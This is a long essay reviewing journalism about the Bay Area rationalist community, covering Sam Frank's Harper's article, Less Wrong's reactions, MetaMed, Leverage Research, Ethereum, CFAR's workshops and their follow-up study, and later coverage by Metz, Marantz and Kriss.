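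The weakest claim in the Harper's article comes near the end, where Frank writes that Thiel, Vassar and Yudkowsky all "take it on faith" that corporate capitalism, left alone a little longer, will bring widespread abundance. He quotes nothing from Yudkowsky to support this, and his own interview suggests the opposite. Yudkowsky expected an AI built without special care to kill everyone, and a company would presumably build it. Vassar's countdowns do not sound like faith in the present system either. The claim fits some of the investors Frank quotes, such as Chamath Palihapitiya, who boasted during the 2013 government shutdown that companies now mattered more than governments.

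Frank's objection to rationalism as a way of doing politics is stronger, and one of Less Wrong's readers made it in more technical terms. To weigh political proposals by Bayes' theorem, a person needs a list of possibilities in which exactly one is true. The probabilities of the items on the list then add up to 1:

P(*H*₁) + P(*H*₂) + … + P(*H*ₙ) = 1.

Nobody has such a list in politics. The proposals overlap, and the best one may not have occurred to anybody yet. An idea missing from the list effectively has a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence will raise it. The reader concluded that people could not replace politics with carefully updating their beliefs. Somebody replied that Less Wrong already discussed plenty of ideas from outside the usual debate between left and right. That may be true, but a group that avoids politics because it is upsetting will hear fewer such ideas.

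### Bodies, quotations and a roommate

Frank describes people's bodies closely. Vassar's eyelid twitches and his jacket is slightly too big. Yudkowsky grimaces as if he did not quite control his face, and his heavy body "seemed slightly alien to him". Benja has bad posture and wears socks with sandals. One Less Wrong reader thought this came close to character assassination and imagined what the same writer might have done to Alan Turing. Another responded by listing Turing's stammer, yellow teeth and dirty fingernails.

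More than a decade later, a novelist at a writing residency in Berkeley reread the article. In *Call Them Rationalists*, he argues that readers trust Frank as a narrator because he places himself halfway between two worlds. Frank admits to youthful idealism and knows some mathematics, yet the rationalists' ideas are beyond even him. As the people he meets get stranger, he becomes the reader's only measure of what is normal. The novelist thought that Frank was making fun of his subjects, especially in the physical descriptions. He reported from Lighthaven, the rationalists' event centre, that the article was "widely derided around here". Lighthaven now occupies the inn where Frank took the workshop.

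Frank also mocks himself, including his hopeless attempts at utopian fiction and the T-shirt he calls a costume, but unlike his subjects he chose his own embarrassments. He partly makes up for this by quoting Critch, Vassar and Buterin for a paragraph or more each, enough for a reader to disagree with him about them. Several people on Less Wrong who knew Vassar recognised him at once, and one enjoyed the chance to "relive being Vassar'd".

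The most effective quotation comes just after Critch's tears and the notes on the wall, when the reader probably feels warmest towards the group. At the party that night, Frank's roommate, a Google scientist who worked on neural networks, called the group the nicest people anyone could meet. Then he asked, "If they were effective, rational people, would they be here?" Frank went outside for air and found Vassar advising an actuary to become a professional poker player and then open the first Costco in northern Europe. The article's tone is much more suspicious from there on.

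A critic on Less Wrong called the roommate's remark "the voice of god", a way of telling readers what to think. The remark is a poor argument, because people take classes in things they are not yet good at, and Julia Galef had told this class that the aim was to become a little more rational, since nobody could be perfectly rational. The roommate was there too, on what he called a whim. But Frank was entitled to print the remark, because he was reporting what a participant thought and included enough about the man for readers to judge how seriously to take him.

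### Forty reactionaries

Frank used Less Wrong's 2013 survey to describe the wider readership, and his figures match the published results. Of 1,636 respondents, 54.7 percent were American and 89.3 percent were atheist or agnostic. He gave the average IQ as 138.2 but didn't mention that this came from scores reported by only 506 of the respondents themselves. A reader later estimated the average at a little under 130 from respondents' scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test.

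He also listed the catastrophes that respondents thought most likely to kill 90 percent of humanity by 2100. An engineered pandemic came first, with 22.8 percent, followed by environmental collapse (15.3 percent) and unfriendly AI (14.2 percent). Most of the site's readers therefore did not share its founder's greatest fear, and neither had most of Thiel's audience at the 2009 Summit.

His treatment of politics is odder. He picked out two small groups from a question that let people choose from a long list or write in their own label. Forty-two called themselves futarchists, who would let betting markets choose government policies. Forty, or 2.4 percent, called themselves reactionaries, and Frank gave these a long and funny description that runs from ethnonationalists and pickup artists to believers in rule by a gold-seeking alien. The same question had produced 206 progressives, 154 social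 democrats and 135 socialists, and Frank mentioned none of them. He also left out the survey's main political question, which offered five broad labels. The four commonest answers were these:

| Survey | Liberal | Libertarian | Socialist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 34.5% | 32.3% | 26.6% | 2.8% |
| 2012 | 36.0% | 30.3% | 27.5% | 3.0% |
| 2013 | 35.5% | 26.7% | 30.7% | 3.9% |

The subtitle of the Harper's article nevertheless promised a report from "among the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley". A reader on Less Wrong objected that the surveys showed a liberal plurality and about as many socialists as libertarians, and wondered whether the site should publicise this. The figures support the objection. In 2013 slightly more respondents were socialists than libertarians, and the libertarian share had been falling. Respondents' views on particular policies were not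 very libertarian either. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was most favourable, their average ratings were 3.8 for a basic income, 3.2 for the minimum wage and 3.1 for taxes.

Another reader thought that publicity would be useless. This commenter argued that readers of a magazine like Harper's take liberalism for granted, so they will see a group as libertarian whenever it has noticeably more libertarians than they are used to, even if most members hold other views. The commenter considered more than a quarter libertarian to be a lot by American standards. Journalists had also not mentioned the site's near-total lack of conservatives, which the commenter found just as unusual.

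A third defended the label by pointing out that the article was also about Thiel and the cryptocurrency developers, who really were libertarians. He or she added that Thiel had money and influence, while most of the survey's liberals and socialists did nothing political that an outsider would notice. This is a fair defence of writing about Thiel, but it does not justify a headline that most readers would apply to everyone in the article. "Postpolitical", Frank's own word for the people in Atherton, would have suited the workshop better.

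The survey's question about "human biodiversity", a label for the belief that human populations differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, gave better reason for worry than the forty reactionaries. The average rating was 2.7 out of 5, but at least a quarter of the 1,305 people who answered gave it a 4 or a 5. One of the reactionaries' central ideas therefore had far more sympathisers on the site than there were reactionaries. Frank could have used that figure to make a serious point that was harder to dismiss than the alien.

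### The argument on Less Wrong

Frank joined the Less Wrong discussion and wrote that he had not chosen the headlines, though he accepted that readers would judge him by them. Editing had cut a lot, including a visit to a start-up conference that would have shown how the rationalists differed from the rest of Silicon Valley. He considered them an important part of the Bay Area that outsiders ignored or misunderstood. He still struggled with how they combined concern for all humanity with elitism, and joked that within a year he might be a neoreactionary. One reader took this seriously and warned him against becoming one, and Frank had to explain that he had been joking.

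The members liked Frank for turning up. One called the article the best they had seen on their subculture. Another compared it to a travel book, saying Frank wanted to convey his dizziness at meeting so many unfamiliar people, not to assess MIRI's work. Commenters in the thread made few factual corrections. One was that Google had many directors of engineering, whereas Frank's wording implied that Kurzweil was the only one.

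Galef was indignant that Frank had called CFAR "overhygienic". She thought it unfair to mock a four-day event with forty people for encouraging them to use hand sanitiser. Frank had meant epistemic hygiene, the habit of keeping bad reasoning out of one's beliefs, but the adjective alone did not make his criticism clear even to Galef, who was best placed to answer it. By the time he explained what he meant, other members were calculating the risk of death from eating leftovers.

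Many commenters had also read only part of the article. The post that opened the discussion reproduced the passages on Less Wrong, MIRI and CFAR but left out the beginning and end, including Occupy, the arrest and most of the material on Ethereum. These readers therefore saw the writer's remarks about people's jackets without first learning what he believed or was looking for. At least two people found the full text kinder than the excerpts.

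Some members who enjoyed the article still thought it had done harm. One argued that a reader of the magazine who next heard about dangerous AI would remember a man who could not control his face, and would laugh and move on. Another compared this to inoculation, saying that people who first meet a silly version of an idea may resist the serious version later. On this view, MIRI needed to persuade computer scientists, had no use for general fame, and should avoid publicity unless somebody could explain how a particular article would reduce the risk from AI.

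The other side replied that most readers soon forget what they read, and that looking strange does little damage to people who also look influential. They also cited a well-known psychological finding that people who care about an issue tend to see neutral coverage as hostile to them. The critics said that members already felt warmly about MIRI and so underestimated how odd it would look to outsiders. Both effects are real and push in opposite directions, so members could not settle the matter by examining their own reactions. They could have shown the article to a few dozen people who had never heard of MIRI and asked them about AI afterwards, but nobody in the discussion seems to have tried this.

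Readers also disagreed about whether to talk to Frank at all. One thought that news organisations depend on page views and usually get things wrong, and suggested hiring a publicist instead. Others pointed out that Harper's depended mainly on subscriptions, and that a reporter can still write the story without an interview. Silence would have made this article worse for the rationalists, who come across best in the passages on Benja's doubts, Critch's gratitude and Yudkowsky's explanation of his plan, all of which Frank gathered in person. A longtime member added that the article could have been far worse, since Frank had barely mentioned Roko's basilisk, the subject Yudkowsky had banned in 2010, and had said nothing about frozen heads.

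### MetaMed

MetaMed was the first of the projects in the article to fail. Vassar had formally started it in August 2012 with $500,000 from Thiel, according to a HealthWorks Collective report from the company's launch. It had about twenty staff, with Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers, as chairman of the board and Zvi Mowshowitz as chief executive. For a fee, its researchers would search the medical literature on a client's illness, discard badly designed studies and report what the rest implied. Vassar aimed it at people who had already spent tens of thousands of dollars on treatment and been disappointed.

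A Less Wrong post, *MetaMed*, urged readers to send it customers, arguing that such a service would become affordable only if somebody paid for it while it was new and expensive. Some readers asked for a disclosure that MetaMed and MIRI shared backers. MetaMed's reports started at $5,000. Frank heard prices from $25,000 for a literature review to a few hundred thousand dollars for a personalised study. Vassar told him he wanted the company valued at pi billion dollars, partly to make Thiel regret investing so little.

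The company closed in 2015. In *The Thing and the Symbolic Representation of The Thing*, Mowshowitz wrote that it had rested on the single idea that people would pay at least a small fraction of what life-saving information was worth to them, and that experience had "conclusively falsified" this idea. Well over a hundred people told the company they believed it had such information or could get it, but most bought nothing. Those who did buy usually chose a small project and haggled to make it smaller.

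After more than a year and over forty cases, the staff realised that clients were judging a report by whether it looked expensive. One unhappy client showed them the colourful packet he or she had wanted, which was out of date and lacked the information the client needed. MetaMed began to focus on handsome layouts and grey-haired doctors who spoke with authority, which raised its costs and therefore its prices. Mowshowitz drew on the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people use medicine largely to show that they care.

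Mowshowitz set aside two other explanations, that the research was not good enough and that the company was bad at selling it. He thought the research was good but admitted that he was biased. A doctor commenting online preferred the simpler explanation that medicine mostly does try to heal people and does it fairly well, and that MetaMed could not do much better. Another critic had asked at the launch what MetaMed offered that UpToDate, a reference service for doctors, did not already provide more cheaply. Mowshowitz's evidence also depends on taking people at their word. It is easy to tell an enthusiastic salesman that you believe him, and the people who refused to pay may simply not have believed him.

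Vassar had told Frank that MetaMed was "not really about medicine" and that its success would signal that reason works. When it launched, a reader asked whether the site should decide in advance how far to change its opinion of rationality in the light of the result. "Definitely," Vassar answered, though he thought other people should choose the amount. The writer and researcher Gwern Branwen replied that the amount would be tiny, because more than 95 percent of start-ups fail anyway. Suppose that rationality doubles a company's chance of success from 5 percent to 10 percent. Somebody who began with even odds that it does so, and then saw the company fail, should end with a probability of

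0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 0.49.

The failure moves the estimate by about one percentage point. Success would have moved it to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or about 67 percent. MetaMed's success would therefore have been good evidence for the rationalists' methods, but its closure is hardly any evidence against them. The way it failed is more informative, because its staff had trained themselves to notice their mistakes and still took over a year to find out what customers were paying for.

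### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders, who taught a class at the workshop, ran Leverage Research, a nonprofit that Thiel also funded. Anders had developed Connection Theory, a theory of human psychology, while a philosophy student at Rutgers. Leverage's published plan for the world had nearly 300 steps, starting with an investigation of how to do philosophy and ending with "We have an optimal world" and "Done." In an intermediate stage, more than 2,000 reliably kind people would gain enough power to guide the world.

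On the Saturday night, Anders left early to supervise a sleep experiment that staff were running on themselves. They slept four hours a day, three at night and the rest in three twenty-minute naps. Anders was already on such a schedule and told Frank that he worked 105 hours a week, or three quarters of the time he was awake. Frank reported this deadpan, as one more example of people far more organised than he was.

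Leverage grew into a community of several dozen people, many of whom lived together and worked on one another's minds in long introspective sessions. It broke up in 2019, and Anders kept the name for a much smaller institute that studied the history of science. In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a member in the group's last years, published an account of lasting psychological harm. She wrote that the people who led members through these sessions could also have power over their jobs, and that her part of the group had spent hours trying to rid its members of "demons" that they believed a rival faction had planted in them. Anders expressed sympathy and promised support to people who had suffered. In 2022 Leverage published the findings of an inquiry, which acknowledged mistakes and described experiences ranging from very good to very bad.

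None of this had happened when Frank met Anders, and he would not have learned of it from a weekend at another group's workshop anyway. In 2015, the grand plan, the lack of sleep and the leader with his own theory of the mind made a comic interlude. Those details look different now that writers on the rationalists have treated Leverage as one of the community's most serious failures.

### Ethereum and MIRI

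Ethereum did much better than MetaMed. Its network opened in July 2015, and its currency became the second most valuable cryptocurrency, after Bitcoin. At the Manhattan meetup, the volunteer Jonathan Mohan had promised that "distributed autonomous organizations", pools of money run by code instead of managers, were a year or two away. He was proved right in the spring of 2016, when people put about $150 million into one called The DAO.

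At Harvard, Frank had told Buterin that it seemed naïve to expect mathematics and markets to solve the problem of politics. Buterin replied that it was more naïve to trust corruptible people and secretive institutions, and that it was better to write values openly into code. The DAO tested this view in June 2016, when somebody used a flaw in its code to take about a third of its money. The code had run as written, but its programmers had not meant to allow this. After weeks of argument, and with Buterin's support, most of the network agreed to rewrite its records and return the money. A minority refused on principle and kept the old records as a separate currency. The dispute was settled through persuasion and factional splits, as in the politics that Frank missed from Zuccotti Park.

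Masters, whose notes had first drawn Frank's interest, ran for the US Senate in Arizona in 2022 with millions of dollars from Thiel, and lost. Frank had thought Thiel was looking for a way out of democracy, on the internet, at sea or in space, but Thiel was also willing to compete in democratic politics. That makes Frank's decision to write about power look better than it did to many readers in 2015.

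MIRI's worry about AI was once marginal in the field but is now central to public debate. Researchers still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, but in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, although people still direct the work.

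Yudkowsky told Frank that he wanted to solve the problems of making a stable, self-improving and benevolent AI, and then build one. In 2020 MIRI announced that its main line of research had largely failed, and it now campaigns to stop anyone from building such an AI. Buterin had read the Sequences and told Frank that Skynet, the murderous computer in *The Terminator*, was "a fun joke". In 2021 he gave MIRI several million dollars' worth of Ethereum's currency.

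The systems that MIRI now wants to stop are neural networks. The only person in Frank's article who works on neural networks is the roommate from Google, who came to the workshop on a whim.

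## The New York Times Magazine at a CFAR workshop, 2016

Jennifer Kahn took part in a four-day CFAR workshop and wrote a whole article about it for The New York Times Magazine, *The Happiness Code* (Kahn, 2016). Sam Frank's article for Harper's had included a weekend at a CFAR workshop as one of several encounters with the rationalists. The Times put Kahn's article online on 14 January 2016, and it probably reached far more people than Frank's or Nitasha Tiku's.

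In a Less Wrong thread also headed *The Happiness Code*, the member who posted the link found the article mostly quite positive, apart from some eye-rolling at CFAR's connection with Yudkowsky and MIRI, and at people who took seriously both polyamory and cryonics (freezing people when they die, in the hope that future medicine can revive them). Another member wrote, "Sweet! We made the New York Times!", a welcome nobody had given Tiku's article.

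Kahn's subject was easier to cover fairly because anyone can try a planning exercise on their own life and see whether it helps. Earlier reporters had to describe an intelligence explosion that nobody could show them.

### What CFAR taught

CFAR's handbook, which collects work from roughly its first five years, includes classes called Turbocharging, Againstness and Goodhart's Imperius. Most of the ideas are simpler than their names suggest. Staff took some of them from psychology, some from the habits of effective people and some from their own failures.

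A trigger-action plan is one of the simplest techniques, and resembles what psychologists call an "implementation intention". A person picks something they keep failing to do, links it to a specific event that will happen anyway, and rehearses the pair until the event brings the action to mind. Someone who keeps forgetting their morning pill might decide to reach for the bottle when they put down their toothbrush. "I will be more careful about my pills" is a worse plan because no specific event prompts it.

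"Murphyjitsu" is for larger plans. The planner imagines that the plan has already failed, asks what went wrong, revises the plan to prevent it, and repeats until failure would be surprising. Someone who intends to run before work might imagine having given up by February, realise that the mornings were dark and wet, and arrange to run with a friend who will be waiting outside.

Goal factoring takes longer. The handbook chapter *Goal Factoring* sets out five steps:

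1. Choose something you do, or might do, that is costly or that you can't quite explain.
2. Accept in advance that you may end up either keeping it or dropping it.
3. List the goals it serves, including unflattering ones such as looking competent. Then imagine a magic button that would achieve them all without the action. If you hesitate to press it, you have probably missed a goal.
4. Think of other ways to reach each goal, and look for a combination that covers them all.
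5. Imagine living with the new plan, and change whatever you expect to go wrong.

The chapter's example is Valentine Smith, a CFAR co-founder who was teaching, writing dissertations and developing the first seminars while commuting between two cities. Smith resented the hours he spent marking students' work. He listed its purposes, such as giving students feedback, motivating them and showing that he cared, and added more when the imaginary button still made him hesitate. His alternatives included assigning grades at random and making the course so hard that half the students would leave. While considering them, he noticed that students also waited too long to learn what they had got wrong. He ended up having them mark their own tests as they went along, answering each problem in black pen and then correcting it in red against a solution on the board before starting the next.

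It is a good example because the new method gave students better feedback and saved Smith time, but a teacher naturally picks a case that worked. The chapter rates the evidence for goal factoring as "anecdotally strong" but says the technique does not come from any particular body of psychological research.

Another class sent people to do things they normally avoided. *Comfort Zone Exploration* accepts that people often have good reasons to avoid what makes them uncomfortable, but argues that they avoid other things only because they once struggled with them or never dared to try. It suggests small experiments for these cases, so someone who has always believed they hate dancing could go to one beginners' class and pay attention to what happens.

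### Old quotations and the connection with MIRI

One reader in the thread on *The Happiness Code* saw the eye-rolling in the words "despite this", which imply that CFAR had to overcome Yudkowsky's reputation, but found the wording understandable. The thread also discussed a harsher passage that Kahn supported with quotations. A reader pointed out that the quotations dated from 2001 or earlier.

The dates of quotations matter a great deal in Yudkowsky's case. In 2001 he still wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, and CFAR was more than a decade away. Old quotations are fair evidence of how a movement began, but without the year, readers will take them for the views he held in 2016, when CFAR was teaching his ideas.

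A member complained about online databases that list quotations without giving their sources, and noted that one explained how to cite the database itself. Another was less sympathetic and thought Yudkowsky had supplied "enough rope" himself. In a newer example, The New Atlantis reported that he had observed that only about a thousand people had signed up for cryonics and concluded that the world contained at most that many reliably rational people. The old quotations may therefore have misled readers about his opinions, but they probably gave an accurate sense of how confidently he held them.

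The article should have said more about CFAR's connection with MIRI than an aside about MIRI's founder. CFAR was legally separate, but according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, it first appeared under its own name in a MIRI progress report in May 2012. In CFAR's fundraising post at the end of 2025, Anna Salamon wrote that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to reduce the danger in some other way. A significant share of the workshop fees also came from effective altruists who had heard that the classes would make them better at doing good.

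Salamon was frightened about AI "all the time" in those years, so she was most interested in participants who might do good work on AI safety, give money or spread the rationalists' culture. Someone paying to become better organised would have wanted to know this. They had much less need to know about cryonics or polyamory, because a trigger-action plan works the same way for people who want neither.

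### The comparison with est

Readers commenting on the Times website compared the workshop with est, short for Erhard Seminars Training. Werner Erhard, a former salesman, started est in San Francisco in 1971. A couple of hundred people at a time sat in a hotel ballroom for about sixty hours over two weekends, while trainers insulted them, restricted their toilet breaks and promised to transform their lives. Graduates came under pressure to bring friends and sign up for further seminars. The programme ended in 1984, but a later version of it, the Landmark Forum, still runs.

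Some Less Wrong members had never heard of est. One who remembered it well had read the Times comments and thought that the workshop resembled est mainly in its intensity, and that the price was a separate shock. CFAR charged $3,900, including food and lodging. Est cost about $250 in the mid-1970s, or somewhat over $1,000 in 2016 money, and did not include lodging.

CFAR made its workshops intense on purpose. It tells applicants to expect more than twelve hours a day of classes and conversation, with shared bedrooms and group meals. Salamon defended this format in CFAR's 2025 announcement of new workshops. She argued that people need about two days to get used to a group of strangers, after which they can have unusually honest conversations, and that they let themselves think in new ways when everyone around them is doing so. This is a sensible explanation of why a retreat might work, and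 Erhard's trainers could have said much the same. The member who remembered est wondered about a series of six-hour, one-day classes instead, which would have weakened the comparison to est but also lost what Salamon valued most.

The same member said the comparison failed in one respect, because CFAR did no "upselling", or pressing people to buy further courses. CFAR also offered refunds to dissatisfied participants and later put its handbook online for free, which would be odd for a business that relied on selling secret teachings in stages. Its groups were also much smaller than est's, and participants spent much of their time on their own problems.

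Salamon's later account weakens this defence. CFAR had no advanced course to sell, but it did want recruits, donors and volunteers, so staff could have been assessing participants for those roles all weekend without making a sales pitch. She wrote that staff had sometimes tried to do something "to" their guests, and had claimed more authority about how to think than they deserved.

Friendlier people have since made the same comparison. In the comments on Salamon's fundraising post, someone who had attended in 2018 listed the Landmark Forum among workshops that try to improve lives by removing emotional blocks, and asked how CFAR differed. Salamon replied that she was betting on combining careful reasoning about which habits of thought lead to true beliefs with more attention to feelings and the body.

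Other Times readers said the workshop offered nothing beyond cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. The Less Wrong member guessed that $3,900 was less than a year of therapy would cost and wondered how the results compared. Nobody could say, because CFAR had run only one small randomised trial of its workshops, although researchers have tested cognitive behavioural therapy in many controlled trials.

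### Whether the workshops worked

CFAR's main evidence was a follow-up survey. *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by CFAR researcher Dan Keys, covered people who attended a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015. Keys asked them about their lives roughly a week before the workshop and again about a year afterwards. Of the 196 people who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second, and their average age was 27.

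For each question, Keys divided the average change by the spread of the answers before the workshop:

*d* = (average after − average before) / standard deviation before.

A *d* of 0.36, the result for satisfaction with work, would move someone from the middle of the original group to about the 64th percentile. The survey had 24 measures, including these:

| Measure | *d* | Statistically significant? |
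|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Finding emotions a help more than a hindrance | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often people picked up a useful new technique | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with friendships | 0.11 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

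Thirteen of the 24 measures improved significantly. Chance alone would have produced about one, so people's answers really had changed.

Keys found no sign that participants had become less biased, an awkward result for CFAR, which grew out of a website about bias. In one survey puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell. Of the half of the group who answered before the workshop, 34 percent got it right, compared with 43 percent of the other half, who answered afterwards. That difference could easily be luck. The survey was too small to detect three other biases in participants even before the workshop,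 so it could hardly have detected a reduction in them.

The largest improvements are among the least reliable. CFAR taught people to plan for obstacles and to treat their emotions as useful, then asked them whether they did these things. Keys made this point and advised readers to give those answers less weight. People who had gained nothing may also have been less willing to fill in a half-hour form. If everyone who dropped out had stayed the same, the true effects would be 69 percent of the reported ones, and the effect for work would fall from 0.36 to 0.25. Keys suspected this was too pessimistic. For the last two workshops, extra follow-up raised the response rate to 88 percent, and the average improvement in those workshops was the same as among all 135 respondents.

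The study's most serious weakness is that it had no control group, so some of these people might have improved anyway. Keys gave two good reasons to doubt that they were simply growing up. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year at that age, and people who waited fifteen months before the second survey had improved no more than those who waited six.

Keys had less to say about timing. People may book a workshop when they feel stuck, and people who feel unusually stuck tend to feel less so a year later whatever they do. Keys asked five colleagues whether participants arrived at a high or a low point in their lives. Their guesses averaged 0.4 on a scale from −10 to 10, which is very weak evidence either way. CFAR's small randomised trial in 2012 helps a little, since it also found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve their problems.

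The workshops probably helped many participants modestly. Ben Kuhn, who attended in May 2013, wrote a year later that he used to forget appointments and lose track of correspondence, but now hardly ever did. He credited the workshop's advice on setting up an organisational system, although he had tried to fix the problem before. His account fits the survey, in which people mostly reported running their lives better.

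Kahn's experience as one participant at one workshop cannot show how large the benefit was. Dan Keys later explained that CFAR analysed its surveys in big batches because a single workshop had too few people to separate a real effect from noise. Kahn could see what the instructors taught, how they treated a class and whether anyone tried to sell her another course. But as a journalist she was an unlikely recruit for MIRI, so she was badly placed to see how staff treated the people they hoped to keep.

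The title *The Happiness Code* was also slightly inaccurate, since CFAR did not aim to make people happier. A commenter in a later discussion, *Is there some kind of metric tracking net positive impact*, thought the workshops had generally been good for attendees but had done rather poorly on CFAR's main goals. The commenter added that if CFAR had been aiming for life satisfaction, it should have moved to online classes that changed many people a little.

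### The view from The New Atlantis

The New Atlantis attacked the $3,900 workshops in a blog post that describes no class, instructor or participant. It called the rationalists "Vulcans", after Mr Spock's people in *Star Trek*, for supposedly wanting logic to control all human action and for writing in an "eerily emotionless" tone. The post traced their belief that individuals could perfect reason more or less from scratch, without help from tradition, to the French Enlightenment. It recalled the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about human progress through reason while hiding from the French revolutionaries and died in prison a few months later.

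Attending a weekend workshop would have corrected the post's remarks about Spock. CFAR taught that emotions carry information and supply motivation, and the instructor who closed Frank's workshop was in tears. The complaint about price also needed more support, because the post gives the figure without discussing what people got for the money.

The argument about tradition does not depend on having attended a workshop, and it has held up surprisingly well. After what she called "something of an existential crisis" in 2020, Salamon read the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that a society's knowledge is spread among more people than any planner could consult. By 2025 she was worried that many people in the Bay Area seemed abstract and "cobbled-together", and she wanted to avoid eroding strengths that people have before they learn any techniques. The New Atlantis had accused the rationalists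 of showing almost no concern that their reasoning might provide cover for baser motives. Salamon now admits that fear and urgency distorted her judgement at CFAR. Her later views do not make a link between trigger-action plans and the guillotine any more plausible.

### CFAR now

CFAR stopped its regular workshops in 2020, after about sixty retreats of four days or more. It ran some free, experimental workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022, then announced in September 2025 that it was starting again. It now asks people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, to avoid claiming to be the only one. The format is much the same, with about 25 participants for four and a half days, and roughly two thirds of the material is old. The staff are all part-time, because Salamon believes the full-time work of earlier years was bad for them.

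CFAR now charges according to income, from $1,900 for people who are under 25 or earn less than $75,000 a year to $4,900 for those who earn more than $175,000. Even the top price is lower than the old $3,900 after adjusting for inflation, since that would be roughly $5,500 in 2025 money. The 2025 announcement advised people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first, because there was some evidence that workshops like these could trigger an episode.

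Duncan Sabien, who wrote the handbook and was CFAR's longtime curriculum director, urged people not to go. He wrote under the announcement that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first and had sometimes tried to steer them towards the staff's own goals. He thought this had caused no problem for more than 95 percent of participants, but he did not trust the same people to do better. Sabien had worked there for three years, so his warning carries weight, but he gave no details. One reader replied that without them, outsiders could not judge the warning and CFAR could not answer it. Salamon later mentioned his opposition in her fundraising appeal and wrote that the November 2025 workshop seemed free of the old habit of doing things "to" people.

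That workshop lost about $28,400. At the end of 2025 CFAR had $129,000 available, enough to run for roughly four months. Salamon said she would rather close CFAR than go back to raising money by promising to help with AI. She had hoped to run four workshops in 2026. By June CFAR had held one, near Austin in January, and scheduled another in the San Francisco Bay Area for the autumn.

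## What later articles took from these

Anyone who reads Frank's article in Harper's and then a magazine piece about rationalists from the 2020s will find much of the second one familiar. The obvious explanation is that the early features set a template, a stock of scenes, characters and comparisons, and that later reporters worked from it. The template would have six parts:

1. A sceptical outsider tells the story.
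2. The main scene is a workshop or a party.
3. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel illustrates how odd the group is.
4. Unusual relationships and cryonics add colour.
5. Peter Thiel's money links the group to power.
6. The writer compares the group's beliefs to a religion.

The early features did not all use these parts. Bailey's 2007 report for Reason was friendly to the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky had not yet begun the novel. The parts came together between 2012 and 2016 in the articles by Tiku, Frank and Kahn, though Frank wrote nothing about frozen heads. If later reporters had a model, it was probably one of those three articles rather than a report from a Summit.

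### Four later articles

Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, published "Silicon Valley's Safe Space" in February 2021. It is about Slate Star Codex, a popular blog by a psychiatrist who wrote under his first and middle names, Scott Alexander, and kept his surname private. Marantz's "Among the AI Doomsayers" (The New Yorker, 2024) is about people in Berkeley who fear that AI will end in catastrophe. Metz wrote about the rationalists again in August 2025, in "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion". Sam Kriss's "Child's Play" (Harper's, March 2026) is mainly about young founders of AI start-ups but includes a dinner with Alexander.

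| Article | Familiar parts | New or different |
|---|---|---|
| Metz, 2021 | Group houses; Thiel | A blog instead of a party; far-right politics; the fight over Alexander's surname |
| Marantz, 2024 | A home in Berkeley as the setting; the Harry Potter novel | Rivals who want AI sooner; no verdict on who is right |
| Metz, 2025 | The religious comparison, now the main theme | The event centre Lighthaven; a winter ritual; scholars as commentators |
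| Kriss, 2026 | A mocking outsider; a dinner; polyamory; a joke about cults | Rationalists as one stop on a tour of AI start-ups |

The CFAR workshop, where Frank and Kahn both set important scenes, has disappeared from later articles because CFAR stopped holding regular workshops in 2020. Later articles still cover rationalists' relationships, but more briefly. Tiku gave them much of an article, while Kriss covers them with one word, "polycules", meaning groups of people connected by polyamorous relationships. In a paragraph that Delight Springs' *Rationalists* (2026) quotes, he says rationalism is, depending on whom one asks, a major intellectual movement, a nerdy subculture, or a small network of friends and "polycules".

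Kriss also writes that rationalists want to abandon every existing way of acquiring knowledge and start again from Bayes' theorem. The New Atlantis made much the same complaint when it attacked CFAR's prices. Both exaggerate, since CFAR took some of its techniques from academic psychology.

The biggest change is how much the group matters. Tiku and Frank had to persuade readers that a few hundred eccentric people deserved their attention, and used Thiel to do it. Kriss doesn't have to make that case. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Ideas Mocked Over Penchant for Favoring Young Entrepreneurs with 'Agency'* quotes Kriss's claim that the entire AI industry is "essentially an outgrowth" of the comment section on Alexander's blog. Alexander had just told him that rationalists were, in theory, supposed to hate the AI companies for potentially destroying the world. The claim is a joke, but readers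 in 2026 could see why someone might make it.

Kriss adds that Alexander "would probably have a very easy time starting a suicide cult". Like the half-denials in the New York Observer and The Verge, the line suggests a cult without alleging that one exists. It is also hard to know how literally to take Kriss. Velcro City's *Zohran's nonbinary praetorians* compares him to Hunter S. Thompson, because his encounters are so incredible that readers can't easily tell how much he has fictionalised. His narrator may be partly a comic character, unlike Frank's, who was a real man with a recorder and disliked what he was hearing.

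### Slate Star Codex and the turn to politics

The original idea for the 2021 article was unrelated to the template. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander recalls that the Times first said it was interested in how early he had warned about the coronavirus and recommended masks. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) says Metz told him in June 2020 that the rationalists' early success on the virus was part of why he wanted to write about them. Aaronson spent many hours answering Metz's questions and urged others to talk to him.

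Alexander then learned that the paper planned to print his surname. He thought this would interfere with his patients' care and might put him in danger, so he deleted the blog and posted a protest in its place. About 513,000 people read the protest, and about 8,000 signed a petition on his behalf. The article appeared eight months after Metz first approached Aaronson, and it included the surname. Aaronson complained that it did not mention that the rationalists had been right about the virus.

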